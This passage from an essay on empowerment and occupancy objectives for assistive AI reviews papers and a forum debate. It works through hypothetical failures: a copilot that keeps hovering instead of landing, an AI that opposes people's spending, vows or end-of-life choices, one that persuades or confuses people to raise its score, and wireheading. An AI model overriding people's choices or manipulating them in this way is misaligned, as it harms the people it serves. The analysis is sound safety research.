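*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later changed the measure to the person's effective empowerment, which counts only the influence of actions the person actually takes. An assistant that ignores the person therefore scores lower. On a grid with two movable blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as AvE. With more blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. AvE also failed to beat the random assistant in any of three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked. In one kitchen, Cramped Room, AvE scored 5, the random assistant 69 and the new method 91. All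 of these tests used simulated people.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions and with a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees people a certain average reward. But the average is over many possible goals, spread evenly across all states, so the theorem does not guarantee any reward to a person whose particular goal requires giving up options.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) reports a later Lunar Lander study with eight players. They landed in the right place 14% of the time alone and 68% of the time with a standard copilot, but they preferred the paper's own system, which decides when the copilot should intervene, for ease of use, control and autonomy. Landing rates alone are therefore weak evidence of whether people feel they are flying the craft.

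### Commitments that people choose

In the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a commenter cites the hovering copilot as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell replies that the copilot did help at the right weight, and that the game is too short to test his claim. A real lander that kept hovering would eventually run out of fuel and crash, whereas a crew that landed safely could continue its mission for years. Over a long horizon, landing would give the crew more empowerment than hovering.

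This is a good argument for landing eventually, but not for landing when the pilot wants to. Suppose the crew has 6 bits of empowerment in the air and 3 on the ground, enough fuel to hover for 500 steps, and a mission of 10,000 steps. Summed over every step, empowerment is 30,000 bits if the copilot lands at once and 31,500 if it hovers until the fuel is nearly gone. The copilot would therefore delay landing for as long as it safely could, which would be forever if hovering used no fuel. When it did have to land, it would choose the site that offered the most options.

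The reply about the weight has a different weakness. Du and colleagues could find the best weight because they knew that players wanted to land, and they could count the landings. Designers who use empowerment because they don't know what people want can't find the best weight this way.

Money raises the same problem. Byrnes, following Charlie Steiner, objects that an AI trying to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agrees that a long horizon favours saving, and suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the person's. But a discount rate only determines how much later options count relative to earlier ones. An impatient AI would prefer cash to a locked savings account, because cash gives the person more options today, but it would still object to spending the cash on an expensive dinner, because the meal gives the person no new options.

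Cannell accepts that eating an expensive meal alone sacrifices empowerment, but he thinks most other spending exchanges one kind of empowerment for another, as when somebody pays for an evening with friends and gains socially. For the remaining cases, he relies on his proposal to use learned human values in the short term. This works for the meal, but raising a child or keeping a lifelong vow also reduces a person's options, and neither is a short-term want. The AI would have to learn people's long-term values as well, which Cannell hoped to avoid.

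The commenter who cites the copilot also mentions tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean. A longer horizon does solve the problem in this case. Within an hour the tourists can reach only the inside of the submarine, but within a month they can go almost anywhere they could have gone before. They have lost only the price of the ticket and taken some risk of an accident, and Cannell adds that they have gained a story to tell.

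Another of the commenter's examples is a group of environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The ropes are useful because the protesters can't easily leave, so an AI that secretly loosened the knots would defeat the purpose. A long enough horizon would include what happens to the tree. Before the protest, each protester can choose whether to help save it, and the formula counts that choice as influence. Once they are tied up, the formula no longer counts the choice, and it assigns no value to their having made it. The same is true of any choice that can't be undone.

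The hardest case is a person who wishes to die. Cannell agrees that an AI maximising only that person's empowerment would never support this wish, and he considers this the right result. He imagines Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Beforehand, Bob would have wanted someone to prevent the tumour, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell therefore expects any AI acting on people's considered wishes to prevent suicide.

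The argument is persuasive for Bob because his wish has a cause that he would want removed and that somebody could remove. It is much weaker for a person with an incurable illness who decided, while still well, how they wanted their life to end. Another commenter points out that several countries allow euthanasia. The empowerment formula penalizes both deaths for the same reason, the loss of future options, so it could match Bob's earlier wishes without taking them into account. Cannell also suggests that an AI empowering humanity as a whole could accept some suicides because they would barely lower the total, but the same is true of Bob's death.

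One objection is that people should not have to overpower or negotiate with an AI to get something they have good reason to want. Cannell answers that they would not need to, because the AI would want to give them more power, including power over itself. The AI would have a reason to hand over that power, but it would also have a reason to discourage people from using that power in any way that left them with fewer options.

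### Rewarding the choices an agent makes

Another approach is to reward an agent for the variety of what it does, so that it gains nothing by only keeping its options open. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, set out the maximum occupancy principle, the drive for variety that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite. The agent maximises the expected value of

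$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the variety of the agent's actions, and $\beta$ is the weight on the unpredictability of what follows them.

The formula also shows how strongly the agent avoids dead ends. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and a predictable world, the best achievable value in bits is

$$V(s) = \log_2 \sum_a 2^{\gamma V(s'_a)},$$

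where $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. In a dead end with one action, this gives $V = \gamma V$, so the value is zero. On open floor with five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it gives $V = 2.32 + 0.9V$, or 23.2 bits. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\gamma V(s'_a)}$. If one of its five actions led to a dead end and the others to open floor, it would take the fatal one about once in 8 million tries.

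However, the agent recognises a dead end only if its designers have removed the actions there. In the experiments of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent with no energy left can only stay where it is. In the locked cell from the earlier examples, the agent could choose at random among its five useless commands and get the same 23.2 bits as on open floor, whereas its empowerment there is correctly zero.

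The experiments compared this occupancy agent with one that sought empowerment. In a world of four rooms, each with food in a corner, the occupancy agent built up its energy and explored all the rooms. The empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead, went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. Another test required the agents to keep a pole from falling off a moving cart. The empowerment agent, looking three steps ahead, held the pole nearly upright. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side in movements the researchers compare to dancing.

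The occupancy agent could also act purposefully. In a game of cat and mouse, it lured the cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, whereas an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found a similar contrast in a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. The agent could check whether a source had food only by going there. Occupancy agents visited both sources and often switched between them, while empowerment agents mostly stayed around one.

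Rubén Moreno-Bote co-wrote both papers, and the design of the earlier comparison favours occupancy. Its empowerment agents moved to the reachable state with the highest empowerment and tended to stay there, so their behaviour was almost certain to be predictable. They also had short horizons and no task. The tests show that occupancy produces livelier behaviour, but not that this behaviour is more useful.

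Maximizing occupancy doesn't solve the problem of commitment either. Landing ends the game in Lunar Lander, so an occupancy agent would have no more reason to land than the hovering copilot, and would keep varying its maneuvers until the fuel ran out.

In one experiment, an agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With no weight on unpredictable states, the agent left the fence open about half the time. When that weight equalled the weight on its own actions, it did so almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent valued the pet's unpredictability, so an AI that treated people this way could gain as much from confusing them as from freeing them.

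### Weights, minimums and horizons

The simplest remedy is a small weight on empowerment. In the hall with four doors, an agent with a weight of $\beta$ per bit will enter a room only if it expects more than $2.32\beta$ in reward per step there. This threshold is 0.46 at a weight of 0.2. At a weight of 3.13, which is needed to deter wireheading when the seized signal gives a reward of 10, the threshold is 7.26, far more than the 0.6 that honest work yielded in that example. A weight that allows ordinary commitments may therefore be too small to prevent wireheading.

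A penalty that applies only below a minimum is more promising. If the minimum for a person were 1 bit of empowerment, an AI would not object if they spent some of their savings or had a child, as long as they kept at least 1 bit. It would still oppose the protest and the wish to die. Designers could limit the penalty to losses the AI causes, which would leave people free to give up their own options. But the AI could then avoid the penalty by persuading people to give them up, so this rule would need a separate test for manipulation.

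*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* comes closest to such a minimum, though its objective has no sharp threshold. For one person, and with the aversion parameters set to 1, the AI tries to keep the sum of $2^{-I}$ over time low, where $I$ is the person's individual power in bits. A fall from 3 bits to 2 raises the term for that step from 1/8 to 1/4, while a fall from 1 bit to 0 raises it from 1/2 to 1, which is four times the increase. The AI would therefore have much less reason to prevent a person from giving up one of many options than from giving up their last alternative.

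The horizon has to extend past any temporary loss of options. An AI that looks one hour ahead would treat a two-hour dive as a permanent loss of options. Short-sightedness similarly led Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper to shut its leader out of a passage. But a dive lasts hours, a degree takes years and raising a child takes decades, so no single horizon suits them all. Any fixed cut-off is also arbitrary, since a 30-day horizon would count money locked away for 31 days as lost, but not for 29.

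Effective empowerment avoids the abrupt cutoff of a fixed horizon by choosing the horizon at random, with an average of 100 steps when the discount factor is 0.99. Individual power avoids it by giving less weight to goals that take longer to reach. Suppose a diver has eight goals and needs two extra steps to reach any of them. With the same discount factor and an exponent of 2, their power falls only from 3 bits to 2.94, so the AI would have little reason to prevent the dive. Neither method helps when a choice closes options permanently.

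Measuring the choices people actually make does give an AI some reason to let them choose. If a person in the hall is equally likely to pick any of the four doors, the choice gives them 2 bits of effective empowerment when they make it. But if they have already decided, their action is predictable and gives them none. The measure therefore gives the AI no reason to help people who know what they want. It also adds up influence over time, so the AI still has a reason to put off anything that would leave the person with no more choices.

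Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. The commenter who cites their copilot describes one way to do this, but is unsure it would work. The AI would keep a person's options open until it detected that they meant to commit to one, then help them carry it out. In the grid experiment, empowerment could have corrected the mistakes of goal inference. When an assistant had pushed a block onto the goal, maximising the person's empowerment would have led it to move the block off again.

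Detecting the commitment may be the hardest part. This is easy for Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant, because programmers type their decisions. After each decision, the code that follows from it becomes more predictable, and the assistant can write it. In the researchers' model, only the programmer can declare the program finished. A Lunar Lander copilot has to work out from 20 thruster commands whether the player is trying to land, and a wrong guess could bring the craft down in the wrong place.
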